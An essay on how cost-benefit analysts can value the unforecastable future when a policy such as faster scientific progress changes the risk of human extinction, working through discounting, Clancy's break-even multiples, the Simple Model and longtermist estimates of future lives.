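# How to value the future beyond what policy models can forecast when extinction would destroy it

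## Where a cost-benefit forecast stops, and why extinction makes the rest matter

To choose between policies, a cost-benefit analyst estimates how each would affect people's lives in every future year, converts the good and bad effects into one unit, and adds them up. Governments use this method for railways and hospitals, and economists have extended it to larger questions such as climate change and science funding. The estimates are based on past trends in income, population and health, which are a decent guide to the next ten years but probably a poor one to the next three hundred. Every analysis therefore has a point beyond which the analyst cannot say what difference a policy makes.

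Analysts mostly ignore the future beyond what they can forecast, and for most policies they are right to. Nobody can foresee how a new railway line would affect welfare in the twenty-fifth century, so welfare that far ahead doesn't count for or against building it. A policy that changes the chance of human extinction is different, because extinction would destroy the whole future, including the part nobody can forecast. To weigh a policy that makes extinction slightly more likely, analysts need some view of what that future is worth.

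Clancy (2024) faced this problem in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, when he tried to estimate whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm. The question was practical because Clancy was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds science. Science makes later generations richer and healthier, but it may also give small groups the means to engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones, perhaps deadly enough to kill everyone. His approach shows where the future that cannot be forecast drops out of the calculation, and why the possibility of extinction means it has to be included.

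### Expected welfare and discounting

Welfare here means how well people's lives go. Clancy's scale gives 2 units to a year of healthy life at today's income and 0 to a year in which the person is dead. Higher income raises the score, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The formula is u(t) = 2 + ln(y_t / y_0), where y_t is income in year t and y_0 is income today, so a person with twice today's income scores about 2.7 and a person with ten times today's income about 4.3. With 8 billion people alive, one year of present world welfare is 16 billion units, written W.

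Because nobody knows which future will happen, analysts calculate expected welfare by multiplying the welfare in each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a vaccine programme with a 50% chance of saving a million years of healthy life, and otherwise no effect, has an expected benefit of 500,000 years of healthy life.

Discounting means giving later effects less weight than earlier ones. At a discount rate of r a year, an effect t years away gets a weight of 1/(1 + r)^t. Economists usually calculate the rate with the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg, where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The product ηg accounts for the fact that £100 will do less for a rich descendant than for a poorer person today. The term δ discounts welfare itself.

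The British government, for example, appraises its own projects using a manual called the Green Book. In February 2026, HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) set the standard discount rate at 3.5%, at which a benefit thirty years away counts for about 36% of the same benefit now. The rate is made up of 2 points for the wealth effect, 0.5 for pure time preference, which the guidance describes as society's impatience, and 1.0 for catastrophic risk, labelled L. Health effects get a lower rate of 1.5%, which leaves out the wealth effect on the reasoning that an extra year of life is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Clancy's calculation also leaves the wealth effect out of its discount rate, because his welfare scale already accounts for extra money mattering less as people get richer.

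That leaves two reasons for discounting welfare. The first is pure time preference, which gives a good year of life in 2126 less weight because it happens in 2126. Many philosophers, including Ramsey, have rejected this. The second is that the effect may never occur. For example, the road may have no drivers in a century because the city no longer exists. Someone can discount for that possibility and still believe that everyone's welfare matters equally whenever they live. Clancy discounts only for this second reason.

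### The two-part sum

Clancy divides the future into two "epistemic regimes". In the current one, the future resembles the past closely enough for long-run trends to show what a policy does. This is the forecastable period. It could end because artificial intelligence sets off explosive economic growth, because nuclear war or a climate tipping point breaks up civilisation, or simply because policy effects become too hard to predict. Each year the forecastable period continues with probability p, so the chance that it still holds after t years is p^t. Total expected welfare, seen from today, is then

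V_0 = Σ [ p^t · n(t) · u(t) + (1 − p^t) · n̂(t) · û(t) ]

and the symbols mean the following:

- V_0 is the expected welfare of everyone from now on, and Σ adds up the years from t = 0 without end.
- p^t is the probability that past trends still hold in year t, and 1 − p^t is the probability that they have stopped holding.
- n(t) is the number of people alive in year t if trends still hold, and u(t) is the welfare of each of them in that year.
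- n̂(t) and û(t) are the same two quantities if trends have stopped holding.

An analyst can fill in n(t) and u(t) from data. Nobody has data for the two with hats.

Clancy sets the staying probability p at 0.98 by adding up the yearly chances of a break. The largest is 1.6% for transformative AI. This falls within a range he derives from an Open Philanthropy panel, whose members put the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at between about 10% and about 45%. He adds 0.08% for extinction from causes other than AI, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, and 0.3% for a major economic break, because productivity growth has had one such break (in the 1930s) in the roughly three centuries since the industrial revolution began. The total is close to 2%. At that rate, the weight on forecastable welfare falls to a half after 34 years and to 13% after a century, and the forecastable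 period lasts 50 years on average.

Clancy's 2% a year is a judgement, and a different reading of the evidence would change it a lot. A large forecasting tournament on existential risk, which he uses elsewhere in his study, implies a yearly chance of only 0.05% to 0.7%. He thinks this range is too low, partly because the tournament's forecasts stopped at 2100 and partly because they covered only catastrophes and very rapid growth, even though the past could also stop being a guide in other ways.

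Now compare two policies, A and B, by subtracting one total from the other:

V_A − V_B = Σ p^t · [ n_A(t)u_A(t) − n_B(t)u_B(t) ] + Σ (1 − p^t) · [ n̂(t)û(t) − n̂(t)û(t) ]

The second bracket is zero in every year because Clancy assumes at this stage that the choice of policy changes neither p nor how well people do once trends have stopped holding. If the forecastable part comes to 60 under one policy and 58 under the other, the first policy is better by 2, whatever the unforecastable part is worth. So the analyst never has to value the unforecastable part. The forecastable part is still weighted by p^t, which has the same effect as a discount rate of about 2% a year.

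The second assumption is open to some doubt. Clancy counts as an exit any change that leaves a policy's net effect unknown, but an unknown effect could still be large. A richer and healthier population might well enter the unforecastable period in better shape and stay that way. The assumption requires the possible differences to average out to zero, which is itself a claim about the future. That claim seems tolerable for most policies, because there is no obvious reason to expect the difference to go one way more than the other.

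### When an analyst may leave something out

Climate economists face a similar gap. Their models join a simplified climate to a simplified economy, often run only to 2100, and leave out many things that could happen in the meantime. In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo (2019) gives two conditions under which an analyst may handle such omissions by discounting. First, the omitted event must be exogenous to the model, meaning that its probability does not depend on anything in the model, including the choice of policy. Second, everything after the event must have the same value whichever policy people chose beforehand. He calls outcomes that meet both conditions model-independent.

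Human extinction from a cause unrelated to climate is his main example. Emissions policy neither changes its probability nor benefits a species that has died out. A plague unrelated to climate also comes from outside the model, but it fails the test because its harm depends on how many people are alive to catch it, which earlier climate policy may have affected.

The proof is short. Take two policies and a single year, list the n things that might have happened by then, and give each a probability q_i and a value u_i. Put the model-independent ones at the top of the list, as numbers 1 to j. The expected value of either policy in that year is

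V = (q_1u_1 + … + q_ju_j) + (q_{j+1}u_{j+1} + … + q_nu_n)

Switching policies doesn't change the probabilities q_1 to q_j (the first condition) or the values u_1 to u_j (the second). The first bracket is therefore the same for both policies and cancels in the subtraction. The probabilities in the second bracket add up to less than 1 because they cover only the cases in which no model-independent event happens. An analyst who runs a model as though its results were certain has to scale those results down to match.

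The proof does not involve time, but the scaling gets steeper over time because the chance that at least one such event has already happened can only grow. If the yearly chance is constant, the result is an ordinary discount rate, and Clancy's p^t is an example.

For climate policy, Mintz-Woo tentatively suggests a rate of 0.12% a year. He takes 0.1% from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics as the chance of extinction from other causes, which comes to roughly 10% by 2100. He then adds 0.01% each for the chance that humanity leaves Earth and the chance that people stay but live sheltered from the climate. Clancy's rate is about seventeen times higher. Most of the gap comes from AI, since Mintz-Woo decided not to take surveys predicting human-level AI within a few decades seriously because such predictions have a poor record.

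Derek Parfit had already objected to discounting of this general kind, holding that distance in time, like distance in space, is no reason to count a person for less. Mintz-Woo agrees, but answers that a probability discount doesn't do this. A coin toss that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails is worth £5 before the toss, although no outcome pays £5. Similarly, a future person's welfare counts in full if she exists and the policy reaches her, and the discount reflects the chance that she won't exist or the policy won't reach her. Parfit also complained that a discount rate misstates people's moral view, because it makes distant harms look less important when they are only less likely. Mintz-Woo finds this odd, since a present value is a tool for weighing costs, not a measure of moral importance. Parfit has a point about presentation, though, because someone who sees only the figure 3.5%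 cannot tell how much of it is impatience.

John Broome objects that discounting makes values depend absurdly on the date of the person judging. People living before Caesar's wars, discounting at any ordinary rate, would have rated the deaths in the World Wars as a smaller loss than the deaths in Caesar's wars. Mintz-Woo replies that for those early people, the World Wars might never have happened or might have been beyond their influence, while people today know that they did happen. This seems right as a defence of probability discounting. If the early people had known for certain that the World Wars were coming, they would have had no uncertainty to discount for, and only pure time preference could have produced the absurd ranking.

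Broome also proposes that analysts list every scenario with its probability and value and show the full calculation, rather than include unlikely events in a discount rate. Mintz-Woo concedes that this would be ideal. He discounts anyway because the full calculation needs a value for every outcome, and some outcomes, especially extinction, are very difficult to value. With a discount rate, the analyst only needs to know that such an outcome has the same value under both policies.

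### The catastrophe allowance in British government appraisal

HM Treasury's L, set at 1%, is a rougher, official version of this idea. Under the guidance, it covers unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters with no direct connection to the project. It also includes a small premium, unrelated to human survival, because a project's costs and benefits tend to rise and fall with national income. If the full 1% were a yearly chance of catastrophe, it would be ten times Stern's figure and would imply a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century.

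In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) found the mixture unsatisfactory. They say L combines existential risk, individual mortality risk and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". They advised keeping the 1% but treating it wholly as a premium for benefits that move with the economy, and dealing with disasters and obsolescence elsewhere in the calculation. For effects more than about 125 years away, they wanted explicit welfare analysis instead of a standard rate. The government has since cut the headline rate to 3%, and according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

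A fixed allowance of this sort suits a bypass or a hospital, because building one doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe. It does not suit a pandemic-prevention programme, which is meant to reduce that chance. Freeman and Groom single out such programmes for a much lower rate, 1.5% over the first thirty years, on the grounds that the benefits arrive when society is poorest and needs them most. That is a good reason, but it concerns people who survive the disaster. The lower rate does not account for the value of the future that would be lost if nobody survived.

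### A policy that adds a small chance of extinction

A policy might speed up a useful technology but, as a side effect, add 0.01 percentage points to the chance that humanity goes extinct before the forecastable period ends. Such a policy violates Mintz-Woo's first condition because the probability of extinction depends on whether the policy is adopted. It also violates Clancy's assumptions, and he says his basic framework doesn't apply to such a case.

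The value beyond the forecast, E[V*], is the expected total welfare after the forecastable period ends, provided the risk under study has not destroyed humanity first. Without the policy, the unforecastable part of the sum is E[V*]. With the policy, humanity is only 99.99% as likely to reach that future, so the same part is 0.9999 × E[V*]. The two no longer cancel, and the difference is a loss of 0.0001 × E[V*], which can't be calculated without a figure for E[V*].

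Suppose a policy carries a one-in-ten-thousand risk of extinction, and let W be one year of the present world's welfare. If the future beyond the forecast is worth 100 W, the expected loss is 0.01 W, or about three and a half days of world welfare. If that future is worth 1,000,000 W, the expected loss is 100 W, or a century of world welfare.

The argument is about the value of the future after the forecastable period, because that period alone can't determine how much extinction matters. Extinction would cut the forecastable period short too, but with p at 0.98 and welfare at today's level, the whole period is worth only about 50 W. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing it all therefore reduces expected value by at most 0.005 W, which an analyst can include in the forecast.

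With forecast benefits of 1 W, the imaginary policy would be one of the best in history. If the future is worth 100 W, the benefits are a hundred times the expected loss. If it is worth 1,000,000 W, the expected loss is a hundred times the benefits. The benefits and the expected loss are equal when the future is worth 10,000 W, so the policy's break-even multiple is 10,000. Clancy's break-even multiples for a year of scientific progress range from about 95 to about 91,000, depending on how he models the health benefits of science and on whose forecasts of extinction risk he uses.

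The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a policy that lowers the risk. The value of the future beyond the forecast could also fail to cancel if a policy ended the forecastable period earlier or left the survivors of some upheaval permanently worse off. Extinction is the simplest case because the loss is total, so the only difficulty is putting a number on the value of that future.

For an ordinary policy, an analyst can leave out the second part of the sum without assuming anything about its value. When extinction is at stake, leaving it out treats it as zero, which assumes that the only loss from human extinction would be what the forecast already contains. Mintz-Woo could reasonably avoid Broome's full calculation for climate policy, but an analyst needs it here, even though the value that is hardest to determine is still missing.

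Clancy treats the missing value as an unknown number of years of present world welfare, written λ here, and works out only how large λ must be to reverse a decision. There are four other ways of dealing with it. One is to assume that people go on living much as they do now, and to discount each later year a little for the chance that they don't. Another is to try to count everything humanity might become, including galactic settlement, and multiply it by the odds of getting there. A third is to count only what people alive now would lose by dying, which leaves out everyone who would have been born later. The last is to look for a way to decide without giving the future a single value.

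## Projecting present conditions forward and discounting them

A break-even multiple shows how much the future would have to be worth to reverse a decision, but not how much it is worth. The simplest way to estimate its worth is to assume that people go on living much as they do now, and to weight each later year by the chance that humanity survives to it. If the present year is worth W and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%, the next year counts for 0.999 W, the one after for about 0.998 W, and all years, including the present one, add up to 1,000 W. With a 1% yearly chance, they add up to 100 W.

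This approach is appealing because its answers are finite and fairly moderate. An analyst can take extinction seriously without guessing whether humanity will settle other planets.

### The Simple Model

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, works with a version that counts in centuries. He calls it the Simple Model and credits it to Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk, r, of an existential catastrophe, and every such catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. Humanity gets the value of the first century only if it survives that century, which has a probability of 1 − r. To get the value of the second it has to survive twice, with a probability of (1 − r)², and so on:

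V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying the whole series by (1 − r) gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting the second series from the first therefore leaves only that term: V − (1 − r)V = v(1 − r). The left-hand side simplifies to rV, so

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 0.8/0.2, or 4 centuries. At 1% it is worth 99 centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999. The 20% figure is Thorstad's example of a pessimistic view, and some people who study the subject give similar estimates. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100.

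If each century consists of 100 years like the present one, v is 100 W, and the three totals are 400 W, 9,900 W and 99,900 W. Clancy's break-evens for a year of scientific progress are 95 or 472 using subject experts' extinction forecasts, and 18,967 or 90,964 using those of superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record on short-term questions. The lower figure in each pair comes from the more realistic of his two models of how science improves health.

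At 20% risk per century, the future is valuable enough to tip the decision against faster science only if both the experts' forecasts and the realistic health model are right. At 1%, it is valuable enough on the experts' forecasts under either health model, but is worth only about half the superforecasters' lower break-even value. At 0.1%, it exceeds all four break-even values.

### What it is worth to reduce the risk

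In the Simple Model, a higher risk of extinction does not make reducing that risk more valuable, although it seems natural that it would.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does nothing about later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value, v, and then faces a future just like the one it faces now, which is worth V. Together these come to v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The expected gain is therefore

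fr × v/r = fv

and the level of risk has dropped out. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5 centuries. Halving a 2% risk adds only one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries. Both actions are worth half a century. Even removing this century's risk altogether is worth only one century, or 100 W. An action that removes a trillionth of it is worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good than that.

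This comparison may be unfair, because halving a 20% risk is probably much harder than halving a 2% risk. If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, again written as f, the gain is fv/r, and higher risk now makes it smaller. Going from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while going from 2% to 1% is worth half a century, because at 20% per century, a humanity that escapes one catastrophe will probably meet another within a few hundred years.

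The same arithmetic applies to a policy that adds risk. The imaginary policy has forecast benefits of 1 W and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing extinction. If the background risk of extinction is 20% per century, the expected loss is 0.05 W and the policy looks excellent. If the background risk is 1%, the expected loss is 1 W, which cancels the benefits.

The superforecasters put the yearly extinction risk from engineered pandemics about 140 times lower than the experts did. But someone that optimistic about pandemics may well be optimistic about other threats too, which would make the future at stake worth far more. In the Simple Model, the lower risk and the higher value of the future cancel out. A policy that raises this century's risk by a tenth reduces the expected value of the future by a tenth of a century's value, or 10 W, whether the risk started at 20% or at 0.2%. Readers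 of Clancy's break-evens could easily miss this, because Clancy treats the added risk and the value of the future separately.

Thorstad tries several ways of making risk reduction more valuable for a pessimist. Removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth only N centuries. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every future century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. At 20% risk per century, a permanent 10% cut is therefore worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. These benefits are large for a charity but hardly astronomical. It is also hard to think of anything a person could do today that would still be reducing risk in the year 10,000.

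He also considers cases in which later centuries are worth more than the present one. If value grows in a straight line, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk is 20% and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries at the higher risk and 49,950 at the lower. Growth therefore raises the value of the cut far more for optimists than for pessimists, who don't expect humanity to last long enough to benefit from it.

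All of this depends on the risk staying constant. Thorstad accepts that reducing risk could be enormously valuable if the danger is high now and soon falls to almost nothing, but he doubts that it will.

### The "Paradox of Doom"

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a related conclusion by studying impatience. They imagine people who each have a yearly chance m of dying, in a world with a yearly chance M of human extinction, and who have no other reason to discount the future. A purely selfish person gives next year's consumption a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m), treating the two risks as equivalent because either death or extinction would end their life.

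If a person cares equally about their descendants, the family as a whole gives next year a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. When births replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and the weight is 1 − M, because children make up for a person's own death but not for extinction. This is the same discount as in the Simple Model, with years in place of centuries.

People who come to believe in a higher extinction risk should therefore become more impatient. If the yearly risk they perceive rises from 0.1% to 1%, the weight they give to a benefit a hundred years away falls from about 90% to about 37%. Growiec and Prettner infer that they will also be less willing to invest in preventing extinction, since prevention is a long-term investment. Less prevention makes extinction more likely, which makes people even more impatient.

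They allow one exception, for an intervention that people believe would lower the extinction risk itself. This seems to me very large, since prevention is meant to lower that risk.

The paradox applies best to projects that would take decades to reduce any risk, because humanity may not survive until they work. The incentive to prevent extinction can't fall steadily from the start as the believed risk rises, because someone who thinks the risk is zero has no incentive to begin with. The paper derives discount rates but doesn't model the decision to spend money on prevention, so it doesn't establish the level of believed risk at which the incentive would start to fall.

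The effect may also be small in practice. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, and note that macroeconomic models use about 5%. Adding 0.1 percentage points to either rate would hardly change anyone's behaviour, but it matters much more to an analyst who discounts only for extinction.

### From multiples to discount rates

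Clancy uses the projection in the opposite direction. He starts from his break-even multiples and asks what discount rate would make a future like the present worth that much. He holds population constant and lets income grow by 1% a year for ever, so that on his scale a person's welfare in year t is 2 + tG, with G = 0.01. Year t gets a weight of ρ^t, where ρ is slightly below 1 and the discount rate is 1 − ρ. Dividing the total by W gives the multiple:

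λ = 1/(1 − ρ) + (G/2) × ρ/(1 − ρ)²

The first term is the value of a future in which income never rises above today's level. The second is the value that growth adds. For each of the four break-evens, the table gives the matching discount rate and the value of the future at that rate if growth stops today.

| Break-even multiple | Matching discount rate, with 1% growth | Value at that rate, without growth |
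|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.4% | about 70 W |
| 472 | 0.45% | about 220 W |
| 18,967 | 0.05% | about 1,850 W |
| 90,964 | 0.02% | about 4,200 W |

Clancy himself reports the discount rates for the values 95 W and 18,967 W. For 95 W, he prints a rate of 1.4% and ρ = 0.99526, which don't match. With ρ = 0.99526, the formula gives a discount rate of 0.47% and a future worth about 432 W. A value of 95 W requires ρ to be about 0.9858, so the 1.4% is right and the printed ρ is an error.

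Clancy judges whether such rates are reasonable by comparing them with rates others have used. Davidson's *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022) discounted the benefits of research by 0.2% a year for the chance that a major disruption, such as extinction, would prevent them. Nicholas Stern's climate review, which Clancy doesn't use as a comparison, allowed 0.1% a year for the chance of extinction. With 1% growth, the future is worth about 1,750 W at Davidson's rate and about 6,000 W at Stern's. Both figures are far above the experts' break-evens and far below the superforecasters', so on this approach the decision about science depends mainly on which forecasters are right.

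Davidson, however, used his 0.2% rate to estimate the returns to research spending. Most of the benefits in his model arrive within a century, so the choice of rate made little difference, but in a valuation of the whole future it almost entirely determines the result. The rate also covers disruptions that would cancel the benefits of today's research but leave people alive, and those people's welfare would still count towards the value of the future.

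Clancy's other comparison is with US government practice. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to do cost-benefit analysis in Circular A-4. OMB (2023) set a discount rate in an appendix to that year's version, starting at 2.0% for effects up to 2079 and falling in steps to 1.1% for 2164 to 2172. Clancy uses the 1.1% rate. With that rate, his formula values the future at about 130 W.

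In the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump told the budget office to revoke that version and bring back the one from 2003. The office did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

The comparison was misleading even while the rate was official. OMB derived its near-term rate from thirty years of inflation-adjusted returns on government bonds. Such a rate applies to money, so it includes the wealth effect, which Clancy's welfare scale already allows for. On his scale, 1% growth accounts for about one percentage point of a money rate, which leaves roughly 0.1% of the 1.1% for discounting welfare. This subtraction is crude because OMB didn't build its rate from these parts, but it raises the value of the future from about 130 W to about 6,000 W.

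### How much of the total comes from growth

About 90% of the 18,967 W comes from assuming that income grows by 1% a year for millennia. If income stayed at today's level, the future would be worth about 1,850 W at the matching discount rate.

Half of the total belongs to people living more than 2,900 years from now. By then, income growth of 1% a year would have made people trillions of times as rich as they are today. On Clancy's welfare scale, every doubling of income adds 0.7 units, with no ceiling, so these people each score about 31, compared with 2 for a person today. It is very hard to say what such an income would consist of, let alone whether it would make life fifteen times better.

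There are also ordinary economic reasons to expect growth to slow. In Davidson's main scenario, each doubling of productivity makes new ideas about five times as hard to find, and productivity growth eventually stagnates once the population stops growing. If growth continued at 1% for 500 years and then stopped, people would be about 145 times as rich as they are now. At the same discount rate, the future would then be worth about 5,900 W, less than a third of Clancy's figure.

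Removing growth strengthens the case for faster science on the superforecasters' estimates of risk. Without growth, a future worth 18,967 W requires a discount rate of about 0.005% a year, a tenth of the rate he calculated and a twentieth of Stern's. The lower expert break-even hardly depends on growth. A future worth 95 W requires a rate of about 1.05% without it, still well above Davidson's 0.2%. The higher expert break-even, 472 W, now requires a rate of 0.21%, barely above Davidson's.

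### Whether ignorance is a reason to discount

Clancy gives two possible reasons for discounting the future beyond the forecast. One is a constant chance of extinction, as in the Simple Model. The other is that people "simply know so little" about the moral value of the very distant future that it should perhaps count for less.

The second reason is much weaker than the first. An analyst who is ignorant of the distant future can leave it out only when the unknown effects cancel out, and they don't when extinction is at stake. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1,000 W or 9,000 W. Its expected value is 5,000 W, the same as if the analyst knew it was worth 5,000 W. Ignorance alone doesn't justify a lower figure. The analyst would need some reason to think the future will go badly, such as an expectation of widespread suffering.

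Uncertainty about the discount rate makes the future worth more. If the extinction risk per century is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, the future is worth either 99 centuries or 4, which averages 51.5. Using the average risk of 10.5% would give only 8.5 centuries. OMB's discount rates fall over time for the same reason. OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths for the discount rate and averaged the weights they gave to each future year. The distant future gets almost no weight on paths with high rates, so the paths with low rates dominate the average.

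Some of this ignorance concerns whether a world like ours will still exist. Discounting for the chance that it won't is legitimate, but only when valuing that particular world. If something else replaces it, the replacement has a value too. Discounting for every kind of upheaval treats all the worlds that might follow as worth zero, which is right only for extinction.

Clancy estimates the value beyond the forecast by assuming a steady population and steady growth. Those assumptions extend past trends into a period defined as the time after past trends stop being a guide. He offers the calculation as a way of interpreting his multiples, but anyone who uses it to say what the future is actually worth is committed to it as a prediction.

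One reasonable reply is that predicting a policy's effects is harder than predicting roughly how people will live. For instance, it is quite plausible that there will be billions of people in 2300 and that most will be glad to be alive. The forecastable period can therefore end because we can no longer trace a policy's effects, even though life is still recognisable.

How well this reply works depends on how the period ends. After a major economic break like that of the 1930s, life may well be similar enough for a projection to be useful, but such breaks account for only about 15% of the yearly chance Clancy assigns to the period ending. Transformative AI accounts for about 80%, and after that, a projection of constant population and 1% growth would be right only by coincidence.

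Suppose the recognisable futures have a 15% chance of happening and are worth 1,000 W, their value at Stern's rate without growth. They then contribute 150 W to the expected value of the future, which is already more than the lowest of Clancy's break-evens. The futures that follow transformative AI could add nothing, if they end in early extinction, or far more than 150 W. We cannot tell which by projecting present conditions forward.

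## Counting everything humanity might become

Projecting present conditions forward is of little use if humanity's descendants settle other planets or live inside computers. Some philosophers therefore estimate the value of what humanity could become if things went well, and multiply it by the probability of reaching that future. Their totals are usually far larger than any projection gives, and they are large enough to make preventing extinction more important than almost anything else a government or charity could do.

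### The difference between 99% and 100%

The argument usually starts with Parfit (1984), who asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater.

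At today's population, the second war kills only about 80 million more people than the first, but it also prevents every later generation from existing. Parfit noted that Earth will be habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were a single day, civilisation so far would take up less than a second.

Extinction would also end science, art and moral philosophy. Parfit thought that moral philosophy had barely begun, because large numbers of people began working on non-religious ethics only very recently. He ended *Reasons and Persons* by saying that it is not irrational to have high hopes for it.

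In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that anyone who wants the greatest total welfare should try above all to maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. He uses "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction or of any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In 2013 he argued that, even on conservative assumptions, cutting this risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. That reduction is one in a hundred million, so the claim holds if the future contains at least 10^16 lives.

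Bostrom and Toby Ord both conclude that surviving matters far more than expanding into space quickly. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, cite Ord's estimate that cosmic expansion puts one part in five billion of the universe permanently out of reach every year. If the value of the future is proportional to the space people can settle, delaying settlement by a year loses as much expected value as adding one in five billion to the chance of extinction.

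### How many lives the future could contain

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They collect several benchmarks for how long humanity might last. A typical mammal species survives between half a million and six million years, Earth should stay habitable for about a billion, and stars will keep forming for trillions. They base the number of people on estimates of how many each environment could support. The table shows three of their scenarios, each with and without conscious digital beings. The last column converts lives into years of present world welfare, assuming each life lasts a century and is about as good as an average life today.

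| Scenario | Future lives | Approximate multiple, λ |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for a million years | 10^14 | 10^6 |
| Earth only, with digital life | 10^18 | 10^10 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^19 |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10^30 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^28 |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10^45 | 10^37 |

Even the smallest of these futures, at about 1.25 million W, is worth nearly fourteen times Clancy's highest break-even multiple of 91,000.

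Nobody knows which scenario is right, but a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number of lives, while a small chance of a much larger future can multiply it. Suppose the best guess is 10 billion people per century for a million years. Adding a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for a hundred million years makes the expected number of lives about a hundred times larger.

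Clancy makes the same point with a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy. If a settled Milky Way would support 10^36 lives, that chance adds 10^24 expected lives, or about 10^16 W. A guaranteed million years on Earth would add one ten-billionth as much. The most likely future is therefore a poor guide to λ, because λ is an average and almost all of it can come from a future that will almost certainly never happen.

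This also makes λ extremely hard to estimate. If the chance of settling the galaxy is one in a quadrillion instead of one in a trillion, λ is a thousand times smaller, and no evidence available today could distinguish those probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill use an estimate of about 10^24 expected future lives. They consider this cautious because even a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way would add 10^32 expected lives.

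### Physics experiments and asteroids

The number of future lives greatly affects which risks seem acceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) applies this point to a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Some people worried that the collider might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. For further reassurance, one group used astronomical evidence to show that the chance of disaster over ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

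Kent multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so the limit alone was not reassuring enough. He stressed that it was only a limit and that the true risk might well be zero.

For a stricter standard, he turned to British rules on nuclear waste, which treat a yearly risk above one in a million as unacceptable even when the accident would probably kill only about five people. An accident that killed everyone would kill roughly a billion times as many. Consistency would therefore require the yearly risk of such an accident to be a billion times lower, or far below 10^-15.

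Kent then added future lives. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, the total is

10^10 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^17 lives

This is ten million times the number of people alive today, so the acceptable risk falls by another factor of ten million, to far below 10^-22 a year. Kent called the calculation crude and the stricter limit controversial, partly because it is unclear who bears the loss when future people never exist. He left out space settlement, which would have lowered the limit further.

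A limit of 10^-22 is far below the natural risk of extinction. Kent put the yearly chance of extinction by asteroid at between one in a hundred million and one in a billion. Some people involved in collider policy thought that an artificial risk smaller than this would be acceptable. Kent disagreed, because an unavoidable danger does not justify imposing an avoidable one. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse the deaths by pointing out that far more people die of old age.

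Jason Matheny applied similar reasoning to asteroids in 2007. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), he found that halving the chance of an extinction-level impact this century would be worth much more than it cost, and he saw no need to discount the lives of future people.

Future lives dominate such a sum. If the chance of an impact is one in a hundred million a year, it is about one in a million this century. Halving that chance saves 4,000 of the people now alive, in expectation. If humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of 10 billion, it also saves 50 million future lives. Greaves and MacAskill assume a larger future, which makes the gap much wider. They estimate that $100 spent on detecting asteroids saves 300,000 future lives in expectation, while $100 spent on mosquito nets saves 0.025 lives in the near future.

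### Whether the risk of extinction will fall

All these totals depend on humanity lasting a very long time, which it won't if the risk of extinction stays high. In the Simple Model, a constant 20% risk per century makes the future worth only four centuries like the present one. Kent's correction for future lives would then make the acceptable risk about five times lower, instead of ten million times lower. For humanity to last a billion years on average, the risk would have to be about one in ten million per century. Ord estimates the risk from natural causes alone at one in ten thousand per century, so even if humanity never endangered itself, it would have to prevent most natural disasters that could cause extinction.

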